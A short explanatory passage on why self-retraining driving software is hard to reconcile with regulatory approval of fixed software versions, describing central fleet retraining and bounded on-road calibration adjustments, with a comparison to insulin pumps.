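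Continuous learning is hard to fit into vehicle approval because the authority approves a specific version of the software. Carmakers generally collect data from their fleets, retrain the model centrally and send out a tested version. No driving system approved under UN rules is publicly known to retrain itself on the road. Cars make smaller adjustments as they drive, such as correcting for a camera that has shifted slightly in its mount. As with the insulin pump, engineers can test the adjustment rule before release and limit the size of the adjustments.
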